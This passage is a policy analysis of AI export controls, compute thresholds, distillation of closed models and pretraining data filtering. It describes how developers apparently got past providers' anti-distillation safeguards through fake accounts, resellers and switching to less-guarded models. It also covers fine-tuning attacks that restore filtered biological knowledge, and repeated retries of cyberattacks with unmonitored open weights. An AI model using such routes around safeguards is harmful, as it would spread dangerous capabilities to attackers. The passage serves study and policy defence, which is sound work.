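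Changes in the lag are also hard to interpret, because a lag in months depends on how fast the leaders are improving as well as on how far ahead they are. If the best closed models gain 12 points a year on some index and an open-weight model is 6 points behind, the lag is six months. If the leaders speed up to 24 points a year and the open model stays 6 points behind, the lag falls to three months. A shrinking lag can therefore reflect faster progress everywhere, including in the United States.

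All the lag figures above also date from before November 2026. They reflect controls that let Chinese companies rent the restricted chips abroad and, from January, let exporters apply to sell them H200s. The figures are fair evidence against that policy but poor evidence about one that closes the rental market. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot also call for caution, because AI companies often miss release dates and we do not know when GLM-5.5 would have appeared without the rule.

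Comparing Chinese developers with each other would be more informative than looking at the overall lag. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on rented Nvidia chips than DeepSeek does. If their releases slow down during 2027 and DeepSeek's do not, the new rule is a likely cause. If all three slow down equally, something else may be responsible, such as the American safeguards against distillation. The comparison will be imperfect because problems with training on Huawei's chips could also delay DeepSeek. It will also depend on how many licences BIS grants. An overseas data centre with a licence can keep renting thousands of chips to Moonshot, in which case an on-time release of Kimi K4 would be better evidence about the licensing than about whether developers need the chips.

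## Can a compute threshold pick out the dangerous models?

Chip controls limit how much computing a developer can buy or rent. A compute threshold uses the same quantity to decide which models a law covers. Anyone who wants developers to test dangerous models before release needs some dividing line, since nobody can test every model in depth. Lawmakers and officials in Washington, Brussels, Sacramento and Beijing have drawn or proposed compute thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds suit the largest closed models better than open-weight ones, whose developers tend to reach the same abilities later and with less compute.

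### Why lawmakers count operations

Testers can measure a model's abilities only once it exists, but they can estimate its training compute much earlier because developers set their budgets before training begins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set out the AI Diffusion Rule, cited these budgets and called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance. A government can also roughly check the estimate against the number of chips a company owns, since ten thousand H100s would need almost ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

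*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how the idea that compute tracks ability reached lawmakers. The idea comes from the scaling laws, which researchers at Baidu and OpenAI worked out. Later work on the Chinchilla models showed how best to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. Other researchers reported that some abilities were absent from smaller models and appeared suddenly in large ones, which encouraged officials to look for a compute threshold that no developer should cross unnoticed.

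President Biden set the first such threshold in an October 2023 executive order. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later rules kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

BIS gave two reasons for using 10²⁶ in the AI Diffusion Rule. The first was that government experts expected models of that size to make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. The second was that controlling smaller models would have achieved nothing, because they were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers. The second reason concerns what the government could still control rather than where danger begins. BIS said that smaller models had already shown "concerning capabilities".

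BIS also limited its claim about compute and performance to cases where the model's architecture stays fixed. Developers of open-weight models have since changed their architectures a great deal.

### Working out the number

By the usual formula, pretraining takes 6 FLOP per active parameter for each training token. The network uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and calculating how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

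Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (50 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need far more for the same size and data:

6 × (2.8 × 10¹²) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training the dense model takes five times the 10²⁶ threshold, while the mixture-of-experts model falls just under the European threshold of 10²⁵, although the two have the same number of parameters. The dense model would probably be more capable, but not by as much as its 56 times greater compute suggests, because developers choose mixture of experts to get more capability per operation. ChinaTalk (2026) makes this point about Chinese developers, who use the design because they are short of chips. Counting operations makes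 their models look weaker than they are.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model (Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025). To pass 10²⁶ FLOP, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens.

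### How four rules treat open weights

The four main rules put their lines in similar places but attach very different consequences to them:

| Rule | Line | What follows for models over the line | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | A licence to send the weights abroad | Excluded |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Covered, and open-source models lose their lighter duties |
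| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety information and incident reports | Covered in the same way as closed models |
| China's draft, October 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking | A licence to send the technology abroad | Covered, with automatic licences for open release |

BIS gave several reasons for leaving open weights out of the AI Diffusion Rule. It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less compute and closed developers kept their better methods secret. It also thought the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study safety and defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build specialised products such as translation software, and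 governments could examine the models for themselves.

The first reason, that no open model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, is rather circular. The exemption has no effect until somebody publishes an open model above that threshold, and then the reason no longer applies. The argument about benefits is stronger, but it depends on how dangerous open models are at the time, which BIS promised to keep monitoring.

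The rule's other exemption, for closed models weaker than the best open one, was also defined by compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the cut-off at the amount of compute needed to match the best published model on common benchmarks. If a developer had released open weights as good as a typical model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the cut-off for closed models would have risen to that level. This made sense for an export rule, but as a safety rule it would have been counterproductive, because each stronger open release would have loosened controls on closed models.

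BIS never enforced any of this, and formally repealed the rule in November 2026.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip much of the technical documentation, but only below the threshold, and it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or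 reach are comparable to those of models above it.

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report when they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights and does not give the state power to stop a release.

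### China's draft

China's commerce and science ministries proposed their rule on 16 October 2026, as part of a plan to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control list. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists these as using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations in training, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and intermediate versions saved during training.

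The parameter condition catches models that the FLOP count misses. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, lists four Chinese models since mid-2024 with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they can easily stay under the threshold. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 30 trillion tokens. It would meet neither numerical condition but might be as capable as K3.

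The ranking condition would probably catch that model, along with others that are not dangerous. The draft refers to public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety performance and training efficiency, among other things, but does not specify which organisation would do the ranking. A small model could need a licence because it is popular, or because it is one of the ten safest. The condition could also miss dangerous models, because a ranking only compares models with each other. If twenty models can help someone break into a power company's network, some of them will be outside the top ten.

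A model above one of the thresholds could still be released with open weights. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, granted almost as soon as the developer files. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, or access to a model through an app or programming interface. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted in Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), thinks it is unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Even with automatic licences, the ministry would learn which models are about to be released and would have a procedure it could tighten later.

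The draft uses benchmarks rather than compute to restrict the abilities that worry officials most. It would ban the export of AI technology that writes malicious code and adapts it to escape detection, if the technology meets set benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software flaws would need a licence if they scored above certain levels. According to Akin, automatic authorisation is available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. A developer might therefore be unable to publish a model that is very good at cyberattacks, however little compute it used.

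Public comments closed on 15 November. Two days later the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) not to treat the proposed bans and licences as law, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described them as a proposal in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). One part has been binding since 16 October and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any listed technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts licensing a model's weights to foreign users as an export. It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting weights on a public website. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. Some developers have not waited for the final text. Ding and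 Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights.

### A first filter or a poor measure of risk

Two papers from 2024 set out the main arguments for and against compute thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then AI governance researchers, defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued against them in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*.

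Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available measure for a first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can obtain it early, and outsiders can verify it. They accepted that it is an imperfect guide to risk, so a government should not use it alone to decide what a developer must do. They proposed that crossing the threshold should trigger notification and further scrutiny, such as capability tests, and that the results should determine any safeguards.

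Hooker replied that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She pointed out that no model in use at the time had reached the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order, so the order reflected a belief about future models and did nothing about harms from existing ones. Small models also keep outperforming larger, older ones. By the formula, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, took about a fifth of the compute of Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from the United Arab Emirates, but did better on many common benchmarks. Hooker recommended thresholds that move as models change, and an index that combines several measures of risk.

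Despite the contrast in the papers' titles, neither side thinks a FLOP count shows how dangerous a model is. They disagree about whether the count is good enough to decide which models to examine more closely. A first filter can select some harmless models, because testing will clear them, but it fails if it lets a dangerous model go untested.

By that standard, 10²⁶ was a poor filter for open-weight models in 2026. According to estimates cited by ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October had crossed that threshold, and the largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Yet in July the British and American testers found that K3 could sometimes take over a simulated company network without help. A government that tested only models above 10²⁶ would have had no reason to test K3. The European threshold is a much better filter because it would cover the largest Chinese models,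 probably including K3. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore fits the evidence from 2026, but only with a lower threshold than three of the four rules use.

Any fixed compute threshold will soon be out of date. If better methods again triple the productivity of compute each year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP will take only 10²⁵ a little over two years later. The government would have to lower the threshold by two-thirds each year to keep covering models with that ability. Developers are also buying more chips, so a falling threshold would cover a rapidly growing number of models, most of them harmless.

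This is a particular problem for open weights because their developers usually trail the leaders. If a closed model is trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an open-weight developer who matches it six months later needs about 0.9 × 10²⁶ at the same rate of progress. A 10²⁶ rule would require testing for the closed model but not the open one, although they have the same abilities and only the open one cannot be withdrawn. A threshold based on the frontier will tend to exclude such models. Hooker's moving thresholds would not automatically fix this, because a threshold that follows each year's largest models rises while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability falls.

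Gupta and Reddie go further than Hooker, arguing that American policy now treats compute as the danger itself and so leaves out small systems built for one purpose. Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on cheap Nvidia boards. A dataset of Chinese origin is used to train software to find radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. None of the thresholds in the four rules would cover either system.

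These examples show that a compute threshold cannot control military AI. They are less relevant to the release of general-purpose models, since a program that spots radar on a ship does not help an amateur make a virus. The small systems that matter more for open weights are those trained on biological data, so the separate 10²³ threshold in Biden's order was a good idea. None of the four rules in the table has an equivalent threshold.

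Gupta and Reddie are more convincing on the politics. They note that when the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy but did not discuss whether the risks behind the rule were real. Because the policy had never defined the misuse it was meant to prevent, nobody could point to evidence for keeping or moving the threshold. Gupta and Reddie want governments to define that harm and measure progress towards it with regularly updated tests that cover data and algorithms as well as compute. This would also give regulators some basis for choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

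### What the count leaves out

A developer can make a model more capable while hardly changing its training compute, most clearly through distillation. Suppose the dense model in the earlier example generates 10 billion tokens of worked answers, and the developer of the mixture-of-experts model trains it on them. By the formula, this extra training takes 6 × (50 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 0.03% of the mixture-of-experts model's original training compute. The mixture-of-experts model benefits from the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the dense model, but its own total includes none of that compute.

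The laws differ on whether to count the compute used to produce the answers. The AI Diffusion Rule excluded the collection and curation of training data, while the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Counting this compute makes little difference in this example. Writing an answer takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the teacher uses about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP to write all 10 billion tokens. That raises the student's total by less than 1%, from 9 × 10²⁴ to about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below even the European threshold.

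Post-training compute is easier to count when the original developer does the training. The AI Diffusion Rule, the AI Act and SB 53 all add the developer's fine-tuning to the total. Counting becomes harder once the weights are public and other people continue the training. BIS chose not to regulate most of this further training. Under its rule, anyone could have added up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model, and more in some cases, without needing a licence for the result. That allowance is as large as the biggest Chinese training runs and more than twice the compute needed to train the hypothetical mixture-of-experts model originally.

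BIS wanted to protect people who adapt open models for useful purposes, but even a much smaller allowance would have been enough for a determined attacker. In its gpt-oss tests, OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of at least $1 million. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, which is less than a twenty-fifth of the allowance.

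Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. A user can let the model reason for longer or try the same task many times. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 2,000-token answer. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each use about 10¹⁸ FLOP, 5,000 times as much, but the model's training compute stays the same.

Repeated attempts matter especially for cyberattacks. K3 had a one-in-ten success rate on the simulated network attack. If each try were independent, an attacker who made thirty tries at that rate would have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be fully independent, and a competent defender might notice the early failures. Still, a model that looks unreliable in a single test can be reliable enough for an attacker who rents chips and keeps retrying with a downloaded copy that nobody monitors.

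### What a threshold can trigger

A compute threshold gives a government advance notice. A developer knows its compute budget months before the model is ready, so it can tell a testing institute when to expect the weights, and the institute can arrange experts and chips. This matters most for open-weight models, which need testing before publication. A university that trains a model with 10²² FLOP would also know from the start that it does not have to pay for expert tests, unless it works with dangerous biological data.

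To be useful for open weights, the compute threshold would have to be lower than 10²⁶ and be reviewed regularly. The rule would also need a way to cover models below the threshold, like the European Commission's power to designate them. Otherwise a developer could design a model to stay under the threshold, or use distillation to give it a dangerous ability with far less compute. An inexpensive preliminary test of all reasonably capable open models could identify which ones need the full worst-case tests.

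None of the four rules uses its threshold to limit how much compute a developer may have. Even under China's draft, a company with enough chips could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and then apply for a licence to send it abroad. The US limit on renting chips overseas does restrict access to compute.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to combining a compute threshold with restrictions on inputs. Its caps on chip exports were separate from the 10²⁶ threshold, but some buyers in allied countries had to promise not to rent companies based elsewhere enough computing power to train a closed model above that threshold, unless BIS agreed. This condition would have used the threshold to restrict access to computing power. A government could go further and cap compute directly by banning training runs above a set size. It would then be blocking models before anyone had tested them, based on a number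 that even defenders of compute thresholds consider too crude for that decision.

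## Can access to training data be restricted?

A count of training compute misses much of what a developer gains from good data, so some proposals restrict the data itself. They cover the outputs of stronger models, which developers use for distillation, and hazardous data, such as papers on making viruses more infectious or the genetic sequences of those viruses. Losing access to a stronger model's outputs slows a developer's progress on almost everything, whereas a model that never saw hazardous data can still be good at everything else.

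### How distillation saves compute

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends many questions to the teacher model, saves its answers, and trains the student model to predict each answer one token at a time. Pretraining also trains a model to predict one token at a time, but mostly on ordinary web pages, few of which show how to solve a hard problem from start to finish.

The saving is greatest on problems that the student rarely solves alone. Suppose a student with N active parameters gets a certain kind of mathematics problem right once in 100 attempts. With reinforcement learning, it has to write about 100 answers to produce one worth learning from. Writing takes about 2N operations per token and training on the good answer takes another 6N, so the cost per token of good answer is

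100 × 2N + 6N = 206N.

Training on a teacher's correct answer takes the student's developer only 6N of compute, because another company has already trained the teacher to solve such problems. If the student already succeeded half the time, training on its own correct answers would take 10N, so a teacher would save much less.

A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. Anthropic's February 2026 post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way for reinforcement learning. The developer still has to pretrain a student model good enough to benefit, so distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it.

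### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In the February post it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told two senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had made nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers:

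| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million, which Reuters rounds to nearly 200 million. The June figure for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, so adding it to the September figure would count some exchanges twice.

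The counts include all traffic, but only part of it became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers the answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least a portion for training. It says most of Z.ai's exchanges during one ten-day period were for cleaning up material Z.ai already had. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant. But a developer can learn a lot from a few thousand good examples, so a small count would not show that distillation had little effect.

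Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times. This denial leaves open whether Moonshot's staff collected Claude's answers. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

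Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says other companies saw the same activity in some cases. OpenAI's similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot offer some support, though OpenAI also competes with the companies it accuses. An independent auditor could use Anthropic's logs to check who sent the requests, but would also need the Chinese developer's training records to find out how much the answers improved a model.

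### Fable and Kimi K3

The US government's best-known accusation, that Moonshot distilled Fable to develop K3, is more specific than Anthropic's but weaker. Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, objected that Fable came out too late, and the dates support him. Fable was available from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, which gave Moonshot only about 18 days with it before announcing K3 on 16 July. K3's pretraining was almost certainly over by the time Moonshot could have used Fable. Some late post-training could have used Fable's answers, but they could not account for most of K3's capabilities.

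Anthropic's own September report doesn't support the accusation about Fable either. It says the great majority of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. It describes only one developer, Z.ai, as targeting Fable, and says that Z.ai gave up.

Lambert's point does not rule out that Moonshot distilled Opus, which had been available for much longer. But a government that wants to punish a company for distillation needs to correctly identify which model was distilled and when, and in July the government probably did not.

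### Does blocking work?

AI companies look for large groups of accounts that behave alike, ask suspicious customers to prove their identity, and block requests that look like attempts to collect training data. Anthropic also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning because the full reasoning is more useful for training a student model. Developers get around these measures with false identities and through resellers, some of which save their customers' conversations and sell them. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts this way. Anthropic's access controls can't recover conversations that resellers have already saved.

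The best evidence that blocking slows developers comes from the people who spoke to Reuters in November. One said that increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Another said they had slowed Moonshot, which found it harder to get data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's instead. The sources are anonymous but have inside knowledge of the Chinese companies, and their account supports the claim that Moonshot uses distillation. Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters.

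Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that measures against distillation would affect some Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing power, because developers use distilled data in post-training, especially for updates between major releases. A developer that loses access to the model it distills from may have a worse update within a month.

Moonshot's switch between teacher models also shows the main weakness of leaving each company to protect itself. If four companies have models of similar quality, a developer needs access to only one of them. A company with strict identity checks loses some legitimate customers, while a rival with looser checks keeps its own. Anthropic reports that Z.ai's staff moved from Fable to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. It also says that Alibaba switched to a second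 group of accounts when Anthropic banned the first.

The Z.ai case also most closely links distillation to a dangerous ability in open-weight models. Anthropic says Z.ai collected American models' solutions to hacking exercises before releasing GLM 5.3. Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse also made its answers less useful for this distillation.

Anthropic also says its research shows that distillation can give a student model dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges it is trained on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It gives no figures for this effect. If the claim is right, refusing dangerous questions would not be enough, and companies would also have to stop bulk collection of ordinary answers. Anthropic warns too that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a student model, but this matters less for open-weight models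 because users can remove their safeguards anyway.

Anthropic argues that restricting chips would also limit distillation, since collecting and using answers on a large scale requires advanced chips, but the number needed seems modest. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges included a 2,000-token answer, the answers would total about 300 billion tokens. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 9 × 10²² FLOP, or three and a half days on the 750 H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence. Chip limits do much more to restrict the pretraining that comes before distillation.

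### What American law can reach

A company that distils Claude breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company that signed up under false names. A copyright claim is also weak because American law protects only works with a human author, and Claude wrote the answers.

Just Security suggests that the injured company complain to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports made with stolen trade secrets or other intellectual property. This may not work for open weights such as K3's, which users download as files. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the agency's power over imported articles covers physical things, not data sent electronically.

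In July, according to Just Security, American officials floated broader measures, including declaring a national emergency to restrict business involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters. These measures might deter distillation by making it less profitable, but they would not stop anyone from collecting answers. Just Security also considers using national security law to protect one company's intellectual property an abuse of that law.

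Anthropic addressed its June letter complaining about Alibaba to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for export controls. Two days later the Commerce Department issued its order on Fable and Mythos. The order kept Chinese developers from training their own models on the outputs of either one, but it also cut off access for everyone else.

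A narrower law could require every company that sells access to a frontier model to verify its largest customers and share information about the accounts it bans. That would make it harder to switch from a strict company to a lax one. It would also make many legitimate customers identify themselves, and resellers in other countries would still need monitoring.

### Open models as free teachers

No such law could protect the outputs of an open-weight model. A developer can download K3, run it on its own chips and generate as many answers as it likes, with no account that anyone could ban. It also gets better training data than a closed model's paying customers usually do, because the downloaded model calculates a probability for every possible next token at each step, and a student model can learn from all these probabilities as well as the finished text.

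Blocking access to closed models therefore protects only the abilities that open models lack. If open models are six months behind, a developer cut off from Claude can still train on the outputs of an open model about as good as Claude was six months earlier. That delay handicaps a company trying to catch up with the frontier, but it makes little difference to one that wants to build a cheap model of last year's standard.

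One successful distiller can also undo the protection. If Moonshot learns a skill from a closed model and publishes the weights, developers in any country can learn the skill from Moonshot's model. American companies can also undo it by publishing their own weights. Once Meta publishes the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as it plans to, developers will be able to distill the model without accounts that Meta could block.

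### Removing hazardous text before training

The second kind of restriction applies to a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether an open-weight model would lack knowledge of dangerous biology if its training data contained none. They work at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each on 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text for some of them.

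Their filter began with a list of keywords, such as "pathogen". A program flagged any document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the total. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a milder version, for the last 50 billion tokens of training, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones to preserve more ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

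The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless itself but close to dangerous topics. For safety reasons, they didn't measure whether the models could help someone make a weapon. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

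The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text they had removed. Protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best of the other protections. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because many users adapt open models for innocent reasons and could remove a weaker protection by accident.

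O'Brien and colleagues report a serious weakness in filtering. When they gave a filtered model a paper's abstract containing the answer, it used the information about as well as an unfiltered model. A user could therefore connect the model to a search engine and let it look up what it never learned. Circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful material, did stop the model from using text it was given. But no combination of protections prevented this when the researchers also fine-tuned the model.

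O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for a paper could read it without the model. This is true of simple facts but less convincing for a very capable model, which might explain several difficult papers to a beginner and work out how they fit together.

### The price of undoing a filter

The ten thousand steps use 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack costs about $50 in chip rental. If a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters needed the same number of tokens, the attack would take about 130 hours on an H100 and cost a little over $500 at their price of $4 an hour.

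O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is not much of an obstacle, but they expect data to be a greater one. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling a collection of truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. For their own attack, they already had the data.

Researchers have since looked for ways to make filtering harder to undo. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them in one extra step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting them. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker needed three times as much medical text to restore the knowledge in their smallest model, and 20 times as much in their largest, which had about a billion parameters. General ability hardly declined,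 although knowledge of biology declined somewhat.

This is still a weak barrier in absolute terms. The attack on the largest model took about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly half a minute on one H100 by the usual formula. Encouragingly, the advantage over filtering grew with model size.

Nobody knows whether that growth continues up to frontier models. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which are the largest in any of these studies. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models lost more capability from filtering and took more training to restore. But their results conflict with earlier work on whether the retraining an attacker needs, as a fraction of the original training, grows or shrinks with model size. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is also discouraging, since halving some of the biology data made no visible difference.

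Some researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model instead of leaving it out. During training, they steer that knowledge into a small group of parameters, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights. Vetted scientists could use the complete version on the developer's servers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies ways to control access to particular abilities, and Amodei's July post for Anthropic mentions modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. As with a filtered model, the safety of the published version would depend on whether an attacker could teach it the deleted knowledge with few resources.

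### Viral data and biological models

Filtering may matter most for biological models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use these models to design medicines and predict the effects of mutations, but someone might also use them to help design a dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights.

Some developers already leave viral data out of their training sets. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its other predictions. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing viral genomes and improved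 some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this kind of filter by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at several tasks involving viruses and about as good at the rest. But in the largest model, filtering made predictions about mutations much worse for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and barely changed them for the family that includes influenza. On that task, the filter would have been almost no help to a government worried about a flu pandemic.

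The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. Restoring the lost capabilities took at most about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model. The proteins came from UniRef, a public database, so an attacker could get them for free. Leaving viral data out of a model therefore achieves little while anyone can download that data and fine-tune the model on it.

For this reason, biosecurity researchers have proposed controlling the data as well. Under a tiered system, most biological data would stay public. A small part, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread between people, would go only to vetted scientists, who might have to work with it on secure computers. Similar restrictions exist on a small scale. Researchers must apply for access to the collection of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks, and the team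 did not publish the documents that its filter removed.

Tiered access would work much better for new data than for old. Laboratories around the world already have copies of the known viral genomes, and a government cannot recall those copies, just as it cannot recall published weights. But a government could require a laboratory to restrict the results of a risky new experiment before anyone has copied them. It would also need a quick way to make exceptions, because vaccine developers must have the sequence of a new virus within days of an outbreak.

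Limiting this data is far more precise than limiting chips. A shortage of chips slows a developer's work on translation and medical advice as much as its work on viruses. Chip limits may also fail to cover the biological models. The largest model in the protein study took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, which 750 H100s could perform in less than six hours. Even the 10²³-operation threshold that President Biden's order set for biological models would not have covered it.

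Chip controls can restrict an unwilling developer, whereas filtering depends on the developer's cooperation. Attackers can use any open model, so they need only one whose developer did not filter. Outsiders also struggle to tell which developers have filtered well. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. A regulator could test whether the finished model lacks the filtered knowledge, and then whether fine-tuning restores it.

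### Why hacking is harder to filter

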